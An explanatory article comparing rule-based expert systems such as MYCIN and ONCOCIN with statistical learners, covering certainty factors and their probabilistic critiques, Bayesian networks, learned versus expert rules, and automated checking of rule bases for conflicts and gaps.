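# Expert Systems and Statistical Learning: Reliability, Interpretability and the Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck

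## What expert systems and statistical learners are

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge that specialists supplied, usually as if-then rules. A statistical learner is a program that fits its behaviour to examples so that it predicts well on new cases. Expert systems dominated commercial artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Statistical learners, mostly in the form of neural networks, underlie the AI systems in wide use today. Both can do the same job, such as medical diagnosis, but they do it in different ways.

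### One diagnosis, two ways

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University began in 1972, advised physicians who had to guess which bacterium was in a patient's blood before the laboratory had identified it. Full identification takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long for antibiotics. Early on, the laboratory can report only partial facts: how the organism takes up a stain, what shape it has, and whether it grows without oxygen. MYCIN based its advice on such facts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's 1984 book about the project, describes the problem this way.

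A later chapter, *Knowledge Engineering*, reproduces the session in which a user added a rule, RULE200, to the 1974 version. The user typed four conditions in near-English: the organism is a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium that does not keep a certain violet stain), it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), it came from the blood, and the physician thinks it entered through the gut. The user then typed the conclusion, that the organism is probably a bacteroides (a common gut bacterium), and entered 9 when the program prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10. MYCIN split the stain and the shape into separate conditions, making five, and printed the rule back for approval with the words "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)".

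The 9 is an expert's judgement, not a figure calculated from patient counts. MYCIN treated it as a certainty factor, a number from -1 to +1 that represents how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion.

A statistical learner would get its figure from past cases. In an invented example, a hospital's records hold 40 patients who met all of RULE200's conditions, and 36 of them turned out to have bacteroides. The learner's estimate is 36/40, or 0.9. A standard 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 77% to 96%, and with 360 out of 400 cases it would shrink to about 87% to 93%. The expert's 9 has no such interval, but it required no records.

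Records can be slow to build up. Cobo, Borrego and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Findings and Antimicrobial Susceptibility of Anaerobic Bacteria Isolated in Bloodstream Infections*, reviewed more than four years of blood cultures at a Spanish hospital of about 700 beds. They found 75 gram-negative anaerobic rods, and 62 of them (83%) were *Bacteroides*. They counted infections from every point of entry, so the figure does not test RULE200, but it does suggest that the expert's estimate was reasonable. Physicians in the 1970s also had some counts. For example, Stanford's laboratory could report that 82% of its *E. coli* samples were sensitive to the antibiotic gentamicin. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, doctors seldom used such figures except as a rough impression of what had worked lately.

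### The parts of an expert system

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that applies it. The rule base, often called the knowledge base, is the collection of if-then rules, such as RULE200 in MYCIN. The inference engine is the general program that decides which rules to apply and draws conclusions from them. MYCIN's engine contained no medical knowledge, so the Stanford team could remove the infectious-disease rules and reuse the rest, under the name EMYCIN, to build advisory programs in other fields.

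The team had learned the value of this separation from DENDRAL, their program for working out the structure of molecules. In an early version, a piece of code called WEIGHT returned 12 when given carbon, and the programmers had to edit the code for every new element or isotope. Once they moved such facts into a plain data structure, adding an element became trivial. Rules for medical judgement are harder to obtain than atomic weights, and the person who interviews experts and turns what they say into rules is called a knowledge engineer.

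An engine can run through rules in two directions. For example, it could combine RULE200 with an invented second rule: if the organism is probably a bacteroides, then metronidazole is a candidate drug. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. A physician enters the five findings, RULE200 yields "probably bacteroides", and that conclusion triggers the second rule, which yields the drug. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a goal, here finding the candidate drugs. It finds the second rule and checks whether the organism is probably a bacteroides by going back to RULE200, which requires the five findings. The program asks the physician for the stain, the shape and the other findings only at this point.

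The logic is the same in both directions, but the user's experience is quite different. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which suits a consultation because the program requests only the facts that bear on its current goal.

### The parts of a statistical learner

A learner starts from training examples, which are past cases paired with the answer the learner should produce. For the invented hospital above, each of the 40 patients is one training example, and the answer is "bacteroides" or "something else". Real projects use far more examples. In *Predicting Gram-negative bloodstream infection in elderly patients*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their model from the records of 9,646 inpatients. Blood culture results took 48 to 72 hours to arrive, much the same wait that MYCIN's designers faced.

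Parameters are the numbers set during training. The hospital example has one, the 0.9. A somewhat larger learner might attach a weight to each finding, add up the weights of the findings present, and convert the total into a probability; its parameters are the weights. A neural network has an enormous number of weights. It passes data through layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Programmers write that algorithm, but not the patterns that the weights come to encode.

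Generalisation means doing well on cases outside the training examples. A program that merely stored the 40 patients would be right about all of them but no help with a new one. Researchers therefore test a model on cases they held back from training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning model for the prediction of gram-positive and gram-negative bacterial bloodstream*, built a model to tell the two kinds of blood infection apart, and randomly divided 2,118 patients into a training set and a test set.

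Noise is the errors, gaps and random variation in data. Zhang and colleagues started with 374 blood-test variables and dropped those missing for more than 40% of the patients. Noise also includes data that are present but misleading. For example, bacteria from outside the patient can get into a blood sample during collection or culture. Cobo and colleagues excluded fifteen cases because a common skin bacterium had turned up in only one set of blood cultures, which suggests contamination more than infection.

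### Checking either kind

Engineers check a system in two easily confused ways, verification and validation. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, repeat the slogans that verification means "building the system right" and validation means "building the right system". Verification looks for internal faults, such as two rules with the same conditions but contradictory conclusions, or a chain of rules that leads back to its starting point. Software can find both of these faults without any knowledge of medicine. Validation compares the system's answers with what the task needs. For RULE200, that might mean finding patients who met its five conditions and checking what the laboratory eventually found in their blood.

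A system can pass the first kind of check and fail the second. O'Keefe and O'Leary explain that this is a particular problem for expert systems because they are both software and models of somebody's reasoning, and debugging the software does not correct the reasoning. If the user had mistyped 9 as 2, RULE200 would still have contained no contradiction or circularity.

For a learner, verification checks the code, such as whether the program computes 36/40 correctly, but the assessment depends mostly on validation with held-back cases. Validity also depends on the use. Resistance rates from one Spanish hospital may be a good guide there but a poor one on another continent.

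### From DENDRAL to language models

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began DENDRAL at Stanford in the mid-1960s. By 1970 its builders had identified putting chemistry into the program as a bottleneck. MYCIN followed in 1972, and Edward Shortliffe's dissertation described a working version in 1974. In his foreword to the team's book, the AI pioneer Allen Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems", though he conceded that the Stanford group gave that honour to DENDRAL. Businesses took up the idea in the 1980s, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion a year by 1985. Digital Equipment Corporation used its R1 system to configure the minicomputers it sold, and General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. By the late 1980s customers had found the systems brittle and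 expensive to maintain, and funding shrank until the mid-1990s.

Statistical learning began to move out of research laboratories in those lean years, with the hope that programs could learn what people had been coding by hand. In 2012 deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, made its breakthrough in computer vision. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which developers train on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. One of these models, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, ranked first among 74 models on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before release, the underlying model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took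 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in a form a computer can check.

### Two ends of a range

Rules and statistics are at two ends of a range, and many systems fall in between, so the history is not simply one technology replacing another.

Programs can derive rules from data. Donald Waterman wrote one in 1970 that derived rules for playing poker from examples, and Meta-DENDRAL derived rules for the chemistry used in DENDRAL. The clearest comparison of learned rules with experts' rules is in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983), which describes an expert system that covered 17 diseases and held two separate rule sets for the same task. Plant pathologists described how they make a diagnosis, and the team wrote the descriptions down as the first rule set. A learning program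 derived the second from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. On 340 cases, the experts' rules ranked the correct disease first 71.8% of the time, and the learned rules did so 97.6% of the time.

That is a large gap, but it narrows to 96.9% against 100% if listing the right disease among several alternatives counts as success. The team also tuned each rule set's cut-off and scoring method by experiment, which may have inflated both results a little. The comparison covers only one task, with a short list of diseases and a fixed set of 41 observable features. Still, it shows that experts who can diagnose a plant may not be able to write down rules for how they do it.

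The learned rules were as easy to read as RULE200, but they can look slightly odd. One concludes "purple seed stain" from either of two patterns, and the second pattern is just normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no mention of purple. Presumably those three features were enough to separate the disease from the other sixteen in the examples, so the learning program added no others.

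The traffic runs the other way as well, because people can set the numbers in a weighted model by judgement. The pathologists' rules in the soybean system divided symptoms into significant ones and merely confirmatory ones, and the team decided that the significant group should carry 80% of the score and the confirmatory group 20%. For powdery mildew the significant signs are a date in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper leaf surface. The confirmatory signs are low rainfall and a temperature of normal or above. A plant with all three significant signs and one of the two confirmatory signs scores

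0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Under its own rule, downy mildew scores 0.79 for the same plant, so the system puts powdery mildew first and offers downy mildew as an alternative. Michalski and colleagues warn that these scores are not probabilities. The formula is a weighted sum of the kind that statisticians routinely fit to data. It would be a small learned model if a program, rather than a person, had chosen the 0.8 and the 0.2 to match past diagnoses.

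Two of the questions that matter for any system on this range are whether people can rely on it and whether they can understand it. RULE200 always gives the same answer for the same five findings, but it contributes nothing to a case its author did not foresee. A learner will usually produce some figure for an unfamiliar case, whether or not the figure is good. A physician can dispute RULE200 line by line, but Senator doubts that humans can examine the knowledge in a large language model at all, because it is spread over so many weights.

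These systems also differ in where their knowledge comes from. MYCIN's came from a few Stanford specialists, and the 0.9 in the invented example came from one hospital's records. Language models draw on internet text, which Senator describes as extensive and easy to reach, but uncurated and possibly wrong. A language model can also write if-then rules on request, so a rule base may now look like MYCIN's even though no specialist supplied any of it.

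## How a rule-based system reasons with uncertain evidence

MYCIN grew to about 500 rules by 1978, and all but about 60 of them carried a number like the 0.9 on RULE200. The program used backward chaining to pick the rules that mattered for a particular patient. Its method of combining their numbers drew criticism almost at once, even though its advice was good.

### A consultation, step by step

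The Stanford team's book ends with the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a session about a real patient. In January 1977, the 34-year-old man had signs of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. His physicians did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment. A smear of his spinal fluid showed no organisms, so the program had to work from clinical evidence alone.

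Every MYCIN consultation starts from the same goal, written as RULE092. In the early version that Shortliffe prints in *Details of the Consultation System*, the rule checks whether some organism requires therapy and whether MYCIN has considered organisms that might be present but have not grown in any culture. If both conditions hold, MYCIN lists the drugs that might work and picks the best. Otherwise it reports that the patient needs no treatment.

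MYCIN opens a record for the patient and tries to apply RULE092. It has no information yet on whether any organism requires therapy, so it makes that a subgoal and looks up the rules that draw conclusions about it. One of these is RULE090, under which an organism requires therapy if it is causing significant disease. Significance becomes another subgoal, with five rules of its own. RULE038, for example, treats an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule works out where a sample came from, so MYCIN asks the physician. The answer feeds into RULE038, then RULE090, and finally RULE092.

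The program first asks the physician for laboratory results and uses its rules only if the physician does not have them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, it tries the rules first and asks only if they fail. It checks a rule's conditions in order and drops the rule at the first one that fails, which saves questions. To avoid loops, it also skips any rule that depends on something it is already trying to determine. With pure backward chaining, the program would ask for basic facts at odd moments, which annoyed physicians, so the team made it ask for a few of them, such as age and sex, at the start.

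A physician could inspect the chain at any point by typing WHY. Question 35 in the typescript asked whether the patient had caught his infection in hospital. When the physician typed WHY, MYCIN printed RULE545. Five of the rule's conditions already held: the infection was meningitis, the smear showed no organisms, the infection was bacterial, the patient had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, the rule would support several bacteria, including *E. coli* at 0.75 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.5. The physician answered yes. Question 39 asked whether the patient had serious burns. MYCIN answered WHY with RULE578, which links burns to *Pseudomonas*, and a second WHY with RULE092, the goal rule. It concluded that four bacteria should be treated and recommended ampicillin and gentamicin.

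A condition such as "the infection is bacterial" counts as true only if its certainty is above 0.2. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, the team added this threshold because the program would otherwise pursue very weak possibilities and ask the physician pointless questions, all for a rule that could contribute little. In the typescript, seven rules bore on whether the infection was bacterial. The figure beside the first, RULE148, is 0.19, and the last figure in the list is 0.98. If only RULE148 had applied, MYCIN would have treated the type of infection as unknown, and RULE545 would have failed.

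### Combining the numbers

Facts about the patient carry certainty factors too. An answer from the physician counts as 1 unless the physician adds a lower number. For example, suppose a physician reports RULE200's laboratory findings without reservation but is only fairly sure that the organism entered through the gut, and types 8 out of 10 after that answer. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions, here 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

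0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

This is the certainty factor for bacteroides so far. Now suppose another rule also supports bacteroides and contributes 0.4. For two supporting items, X and Y, the formula is X + Y(1 − X), which means that the new evidence closes a fraction Y of the remaining gap between X and certainty:

0.72 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.832.

Finally, suppose a rule that counts against bacteroides contributes −0.5. When the two items have opposite signs, the formula is (X + Y)/(1 − min(|X|, |Y|)):

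(0.832 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.664.

The order makes no difference. Combining 0.4 with −0.5 first gives −0.167, and combining that with 0.72 gives 0.664 again. When two items both count against a hypothesis, the program uses the first formula with the signs reversed.

The same arithmetic reproduces the figures in the typescript. The certainty that the infection was bacterial was 0.98, and RULE545 gives *E. coli* 0.75. Their product is 0.735, which MYCIN printed as 0.74. RULE557, which uses the patient's white blood cell count, then raised the figure to 0.93. It must have contributed about 0.74 on its own, since 0.74 + 0.74 × 0.26 is 0.93.

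The formula for opposed evidence dates from about 1977. Before that, MYCIN totaled the support and the opposition separately, then subtracted the opposition from the support. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the support to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just under the threshold. One such rule could therefore cancel any amount of support. William van Melle, a member of the team, replaced the subtraction with the formula above, which gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995, for the same evidence.

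### When the evidence overlaps

The formula for supporting evidence approaches 1 quickly. Each rule with a factor of 0.2 leaves 80% of the gap to certainty, so ten of them give

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

A single rule with a certainty factor of 0.2 does not pass MYCIN's threshold, but ten such rules supporting the same conclusion combine to about 0.89, and MYCIN describes anything from 0.8 upwards as "strongly suggestive evidence". This may be reasonable if the rules concern ten unrelated signs of a disease, but if they all detect the same sign, the combined value should still be 0.2.

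David Heckerman's encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates a flaw in the model. People hear on the radio, on television and from a newspaper that the Chernobyl disaster has killed thousands, and each report strengthens their belief. Then they learn that all three reports came from one telephone interview. This should weaken their belief, but the combined certainty factor is the same whether or not the reports share a source.

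MYCIN's own rules could overlap like this. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes RULE036, which gives bacteroides a certainty factor of 0.6 if the organism is a gram-negative anaerobic rod. RULE200 gives bacteroides 0.9 if the organism meets those conditions, came from the blood and entered through the gut. If both rules applied to one patient, the formula would raise the 0.9 to 0.96, although RULE036 uses no finding that RULE200 doesn't already use.

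In a memo of March 1976, William Clancey, then a student on the project, illustrated the problem with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain gets 0.1 in favour of rain, a cloudy sky gets 0.1, and the fact that it is summer gets −0.9. The formula of the time combined these to −0.71. Clancey's own judgement was +0.5, because he expected neither clouds nor a forecast of rain in summer and so gave them far more weight. The 1977 formula gives −0.88, which is even further from his judgement. Each rule looks sensible alone, but the weight of the clouds depends on the season.

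Shortliffe had advised rule writers in his thesis to put dependent findings into a single rule. Clancey admitted that he had read this advice but missed its importance. He had assumed that rules were independent because each one looks like a separate object. The advice is also laborious to follow, because someone has to think through each combination of findings that might interact, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of findings.

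### How much the numbers mattered

Since experts found it hard to choose exact factors, the team wanted to know how much the results depended on them. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases from the project's formal trial in 1979, rounding the factor on every rule to a scale with ten, five, four, three or two intervals. With five intervals, for example, a factor could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. They did not change the combining formulas, and they compared the results with those of the original rules.

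| Intervals on the scale | Possible sizes of a factor | Cases (of 10) with a different list of organisms | Of those, cases with a different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 … 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 … 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 9 | 3 |

With three intervals, a rule's author could in effect choose only between weak, fairly strong and certain, yet nine of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs. This suggests that MYCIN's competence came mainly from which findings its rules linked to which bacteria, and much less from whether a certainty factor was 0.6 or 0.7.

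Results became much worse only with two intervals, when each certainty factor was rounded to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1. This is probably because MYCIN's most common factors, apart from 1, were 0.8 and 0.2. Rounding turned 0.8 into 1 and 0.2 into 0. It therefore changed the content of the rule set by making strong rules absolute and deleting weak ones.

The experiment also tested the combining formulas only lightly. Chains of rules were short and most conditions were certain, so there was little multiplication. Most conclusions came from a single rule, which left nothing to combine.

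The stability of the therapies is weaker evidence than it looks, because one antibiotic works against many bacteria. In a consultation that van Melle excerpts, MYCIN listed four possible identities for an organism and covered all of them with gentamicin. For the meningitis patient, gentamicin covered three of the four bacteria. MYCIN could change its diagnosis and still recommend the same drug. In a field where each diagnosis needs its own remedy, such as machine repair, the column for organisms would be the better guide. Half of the organism lists changed with three intervals.

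Ten cases are also very few. Even with no changes in ten, the true rate of change could be about one in four. Rounding mostly preserves the order of the factors, so the experiment does not show what happens if an expert writes 0.3 but should have written 0.8.

### Two definitions of one number

The formulas need a meaning for the factor, and the meaning that MYCIN's designers gave it does not fit them. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan originally defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards, the factor is

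(P(h|e) − P(h))/(1 − P(h)).

For evidence that lowers the probability, the factor is the change divided by P(h).

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, pointed out that a factor defined this way can rank hypotheses wrongly. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. Their factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. This happens because a factor measures how much the evidence changed a belief, but MYCIN used it as a measure of the resulting belief.

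Adams also showed that much of the model, including X + Y(1 − X), follows from ordinary probability theory if the findings are independent of one another, both in the whole population and among the patients with the disease. These assumptions severely restrict the values an expert can assign. If 1 patient in 11 has the disease and one finding supports it at 0.7, a second finding that meets them can support it at no more than about 0.04, because anything higher would push the combined probability above 1. An expert who assigns 0.5 to the second finding violates the assumptions, and the program would not flag it.

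Heckerman's 1985 paper *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* identified a more basic fault. Under the original definition, the result depends on the order of the evidence. If a hypothesis has an initial probability of 0.4, evidence with a factor of 0.7 raises it to 0.82, and further evidence with a factor of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.41. In the reverse order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The combining formula gives the same answer in either order, so it is inconsistent with the definition.

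Heckerman kept the requirements behind the formula and asked which definitions would satisfy them. There are infinitely many, and all of them are increasing functions of one quantity, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a finding turns up in 50% of patients with a disease and 5% of those without it, its likelihood ratio, λ, is 10. The version that reproduces MYCIN's formula exactly is

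factor = 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 if it is less.

The formula then follows from Bayes' theorem, by which the likelihood ratios of independent findings multiply. For a supporting finding, 1 − X is 1/λ, so these values multiply too. The combined factor is therefore 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y), which equals X + Y(1 − X). In the bacteroides example, the factors 0.72, 0.4 and −0.5 correspond to ratios of 3.57, 1.67 and 0.5. Their product is 2.98, and 1 − 1/2.98 is 0.664, as before.

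The same certainty factor can mean very different things under the two definitions. Suppose a disease has a probability of 1% before a finding with a factor of 0.9. Under the original definition, the finding raises the probability to about 90%. Under the definition that fits the formula, it multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the probability to only about 9%. So the 36 patients out of 40 in the invented hospital match RULE200's 0.9 only under the original definition, and only if bacteroides was improbable to begin with. Nobody can tell which meaning MYCIN's experts had in mind, because the team asked them vague questions about how strongly one thing confirmed another.

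Even with the better definition, the formula is correct only if the findings are independent both among cases where the hypothesis is true and among cases where it is false. The second requirement almost never holds when there are three or more candidates. For example, "not bacteroides" covers *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and other organisms, and one finding changes how likely each of them is, which in turn changes the probability of the next finding. Van der Gaag (1988), in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, also checked the model against its original definition and found some parts consistent with it and others not.

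The MYCIN team did not really dispute any of this. In January 1976, before Adams's article appeared, Shortliffe had written a memo with many of the same objections and five alternative models. He argued that the team should carefully consider one that also used the prior probability of each hypothesis, but they never built it. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they were short of time, and MYCIN's decisions were already excellent. Some of them also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more. They agreed with Adams that the ranking fault would matter if MYCIN had to name a single best diagnosis, but MYCIN recommended treatment for a cluster of leading candidates.

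This is a fair defence of MYCIN, but good decisions about antibiotics do not show that the model's arithmetic would work in other systems. Adams thought that MYCIN avoided problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he warned that the model would cause more trouble in other fields. Certainty factors still became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, and builders often adopted them through EMYCIN.

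### Bayesian networks

The main alternative to certainty factors was the Bayesian network, or belief network, which Judea Pearl set out at length in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In 1992 Shortliffe, who designed MYCIN, and Heckerman concluded in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks overcome many of the limits of certainty factors.

Heckerman's encyclopedia article explains the difference with a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. One rule links the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99, and another links an earthquake to the alarm with a factor of 0.95. A radio report makes an earthquake almost certain, with a factor of 0.9998, so the program multiplies along the chain and gets 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, in favour of a burglary. This result is absurd, because an earthquake that explains the alarm makes a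 burglary less likely. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not help, because the rule would also apply when there was no alarm to explain.

A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. Here the arrows run from burglary (B) and from earthquake (E) to alarm (A). There is no arrow between burglary and earthquake, which states that they are independent. The probability of any combination of the three is then a product:

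P(B, E, A) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E).

If each variable is simply true or false, the network needs six numbers: one for B, one for E, and four for A, one for each combination of burglary and earthquake. A table of every combination of the three variables would need seven, so the network saves only one. The saving grows with the network. Heckerman's full version adds the radio report and telephone calls from two neighbours, and needs 12 numbers, while a complete table for its six variables would need 63.

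Heckerman gives a burglary a probability of 0.0001 and an earthquake 0.0003. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is only a burglary, 0.2 if there is only an earthquake, 0.96 if there are both, and 0.01 if there is neither. With these numbers, the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to 0.94%. If the householder then learns that there was an earthquake, the probability drops to 0.05%. If nobody knows whether the alarm has sounded, news of an earthquake leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.01%. None of these cases needs its own rule, because they all follow from the same six numbers.

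A certainty factor is not a probability. The alarm is about 94 times as likely with a burglary as without one, which corresponds to the rule's certainty factor of 0.99, but the probability of a burglary given the alarm is still under 1%.

A network can handle overlapping evidence in a similar way. In the Chernobyl case, a builder can add the telephone interview to the network, with arrows to the three news reports, so that once someone knows about the interview, a further report of it adds nothing.

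Networks also suit the way experts think. MYCIN's rules mostly run from effect to cause, such as from symptom to disease, because the program reasons in that direction. Physicians find it easier to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom. That figure is also more stable, since it does not change when the disease, or another disease with the same symptom, becomes more common. In a network, the expert can supply probabilities in either direction, and the program calculates the rest. The expert also draws the arrows before estimating any probabilities, and people are much better at judging whether one thing directly affects another than at estimating probabilities. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a system that uses probability to help pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes.

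A drawback of networks is that their parts depend on each other more visibly than rules do. Someone could add a rule to MYCIN without editing the others, but adding a third cause of the alarm to Heckerman's network doubles the alarm's table from four numbers to eight. With ten causes, the table would have 1,024 numbers unless the builder found a simplification. Heckerman accepts that a network is less modular than a set of logical rules, but argues that uncertain evidence is not modular either, and that using certainty factors meant treating it as if it were.

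## Checking a rule base and testing it against experts

A builder can add a rule to a rule base without editing the others, but the new rule may contradict or repeat an old one, and nobody can keep several hundred rules in mind. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a program that looks for such faults. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic. The program needs no patient cases and can run before the rest of the expert system works.

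### Faults that a program can find

Two rules that apply in the same situation conflict if their conclusions are incompatible and are redundant if their conclusions are the same. One rule subsumes another if both reach the same conclusion but the second has extra conditions, so the first applies whenever the second does. A rule is missing if some situation calls for a conclusion that no rule supplies.

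Conflict is the only fault between a pair of rules that is always an error. The harm from redundancy depends on the inference engine. ONCOCIN stops trying rules for a value once one has set it, so a duplicate is harmless until someone edits only one copy. In a system with certainty factors, such as MYCIN, a duplicate makes the engine count the same evidence twice.

In MYCIN, RULE036 subsumes RULE200 because it requires only some of the findings that RULE200 requires. An expert might write such a pair on purpose, so that the stricter rule adds some weight to the looser one. Software can find the pair, but someone has to ask the expert why they wrote it.

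### A worked example from ONCOCIN

ONCOCIN's patients were taking part in experimental treatments, and a written protocol specified which drugs they should receive, when they should visit the clinic, and when to reduce a dose. Each rule sets one value, such as a dose, and has a context, such as one drug within one combination of drugs. The checker collects the rules that set the same value in the same context, lists every condition those rules use, and builds a table with one row for each combination of those conditions.

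The published example covers the dose of Cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, in a combination called CVP. The system's builder wanted to know whether two recent changes, one rule added and another deleted, had caused any errors. Seven rules set the dose, using three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for an unreduced dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. The last two are based on numbers, but the rules mention only the value 1, so the checker sorts them into "1" and "other". Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations.

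| | Blood counts good enough? | First cycle? | First cycle after radiation? | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80 (76 as default) | no fault |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667, 67 | redundant |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | 76 as default | no fault |
| C4 | no | yes | no | none | missing |
| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82 (76 as default) | no fault |
| C6 | no | no | yes | 600, 69 | conflict |
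| C7 | yes | no | no | 76 as default | no fault |
| C8 | no | no | no | none | missing |

In C1, rule 80 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, while rule 76 would raise the previous dose by 50. The two rules do not conflict because rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only if the ordinary rules fail. In C2, rules 667 and 67 both give 250 milligrams, reduced for low blood counts.

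The conflict in C6 is more serious. Rule 600 gives 250 milligrams or the previous dose, whichever is lower, and rule 69 also reduces the dose for low counts. The checker cannot determine which rule is right. A reader might suspect that rule 600 is wrong, because it gives patients with low counts the same dose that rule 82 gives patients with good counts.

Both gaps concern patients with low counts, because the default rule requires good counts. C8 looks like the more important gap, because most cycles are neither the first nor the first after radiation. For C4, the checker printed a draft rule in English with the three conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the expert.

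Suwa and colleagues ran the checker repeatedly while they were building ONCOCIN. It found places where the cancer specialist had overlooked a rule. It also found conflicts and duplicates, usually caused by someone giving a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Both engineers and physicians found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

### Larger tables and longer chains

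With *n* yes/no conditions, the table has 2ⁿ rows. Ten conditions need 1,024 rows, twenty need about a million, and thirty need more than a billion. ONCOCIN's contexts keep the tables small. For example, splitting twenty conditions into five separate tables of four conditions each would reduce the total from about a million rows to 5 × 16, or 80.

Some rule bases do not divide so neatly. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, mention two of their own systems, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the same value.

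The checker also assumes that every fact is certain, so each patient fits exactly one row. ONCOCIN met this assumption, but MYCIN did not. MYCIN could give the same organism a certainty of 0.5 of being *E. coli* and 0.4 of being *Klebsiella*, so one patient could fit several rows. Two rules that pointed to different organisms would not conflict.

Later programs looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, which was built for Lockheed's expert systems and also detects circular rules and dead ends. A dead end may be a typing error. In an example from Preece and colleagues, a rule concludes that somebody is a "PROFESOR", but no other rule uses that spelling, so no rule can use the conclusion.

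CHECK mostly compares rules two at a time, and it reports a conflict only if two rules have the same conditions. KB-Reducer, a program from AT&T Bell Laboratories, can find contradictions between rules with different conditions, and contradictions that appear only after several rules have fired in a chain. For each conclusion, it works out the smallest sets of input facts that would lead to it, then compares the sets for incompatible conclusions. Preece and colleagues give the example of one rule that classifies enrolled university members as students and another that classifies members who teach as staff, where the user has declared that nobody can be both. KB-Reducer reports that an enrolled member who teaches would be both, which CHECK would miss. The declaration may be the mistake, since many doctoral students teach.

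Following every chain takes time. KB-Reducer needed ten hours on a 1980s workstation to check a base of several hundred rules. Preece and colleagues' own program, COVER, looks for missing rules without building the whole table. It considers only combinations of facts that existing rules connect, and it tries small combinations before large ones. If no rule covers a person who is not enrolled and has no degree, for example, COVER reports that combination once rather than separately for people who teach and people who do not. On a base of 144 rules with 49 three-valued items, it generated about 11,000 combinations, whereas the full table would have had 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³. However, COVER may not look for a missing rule that uses two facts the experts never thought to connect.

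### What a clean result leaves open

Preece and colleagues use the word "anomalies" for what these programs find, because an anomaly is a symptom and the actual error may be elsewhere. Suppose one rule concludes M from A and B, and another concludes M from A alone. The first rule looks redundant, but perhaps the second is missing a condition, C. Deleting the first rule would then remove the correct rule and keep the faulty one.

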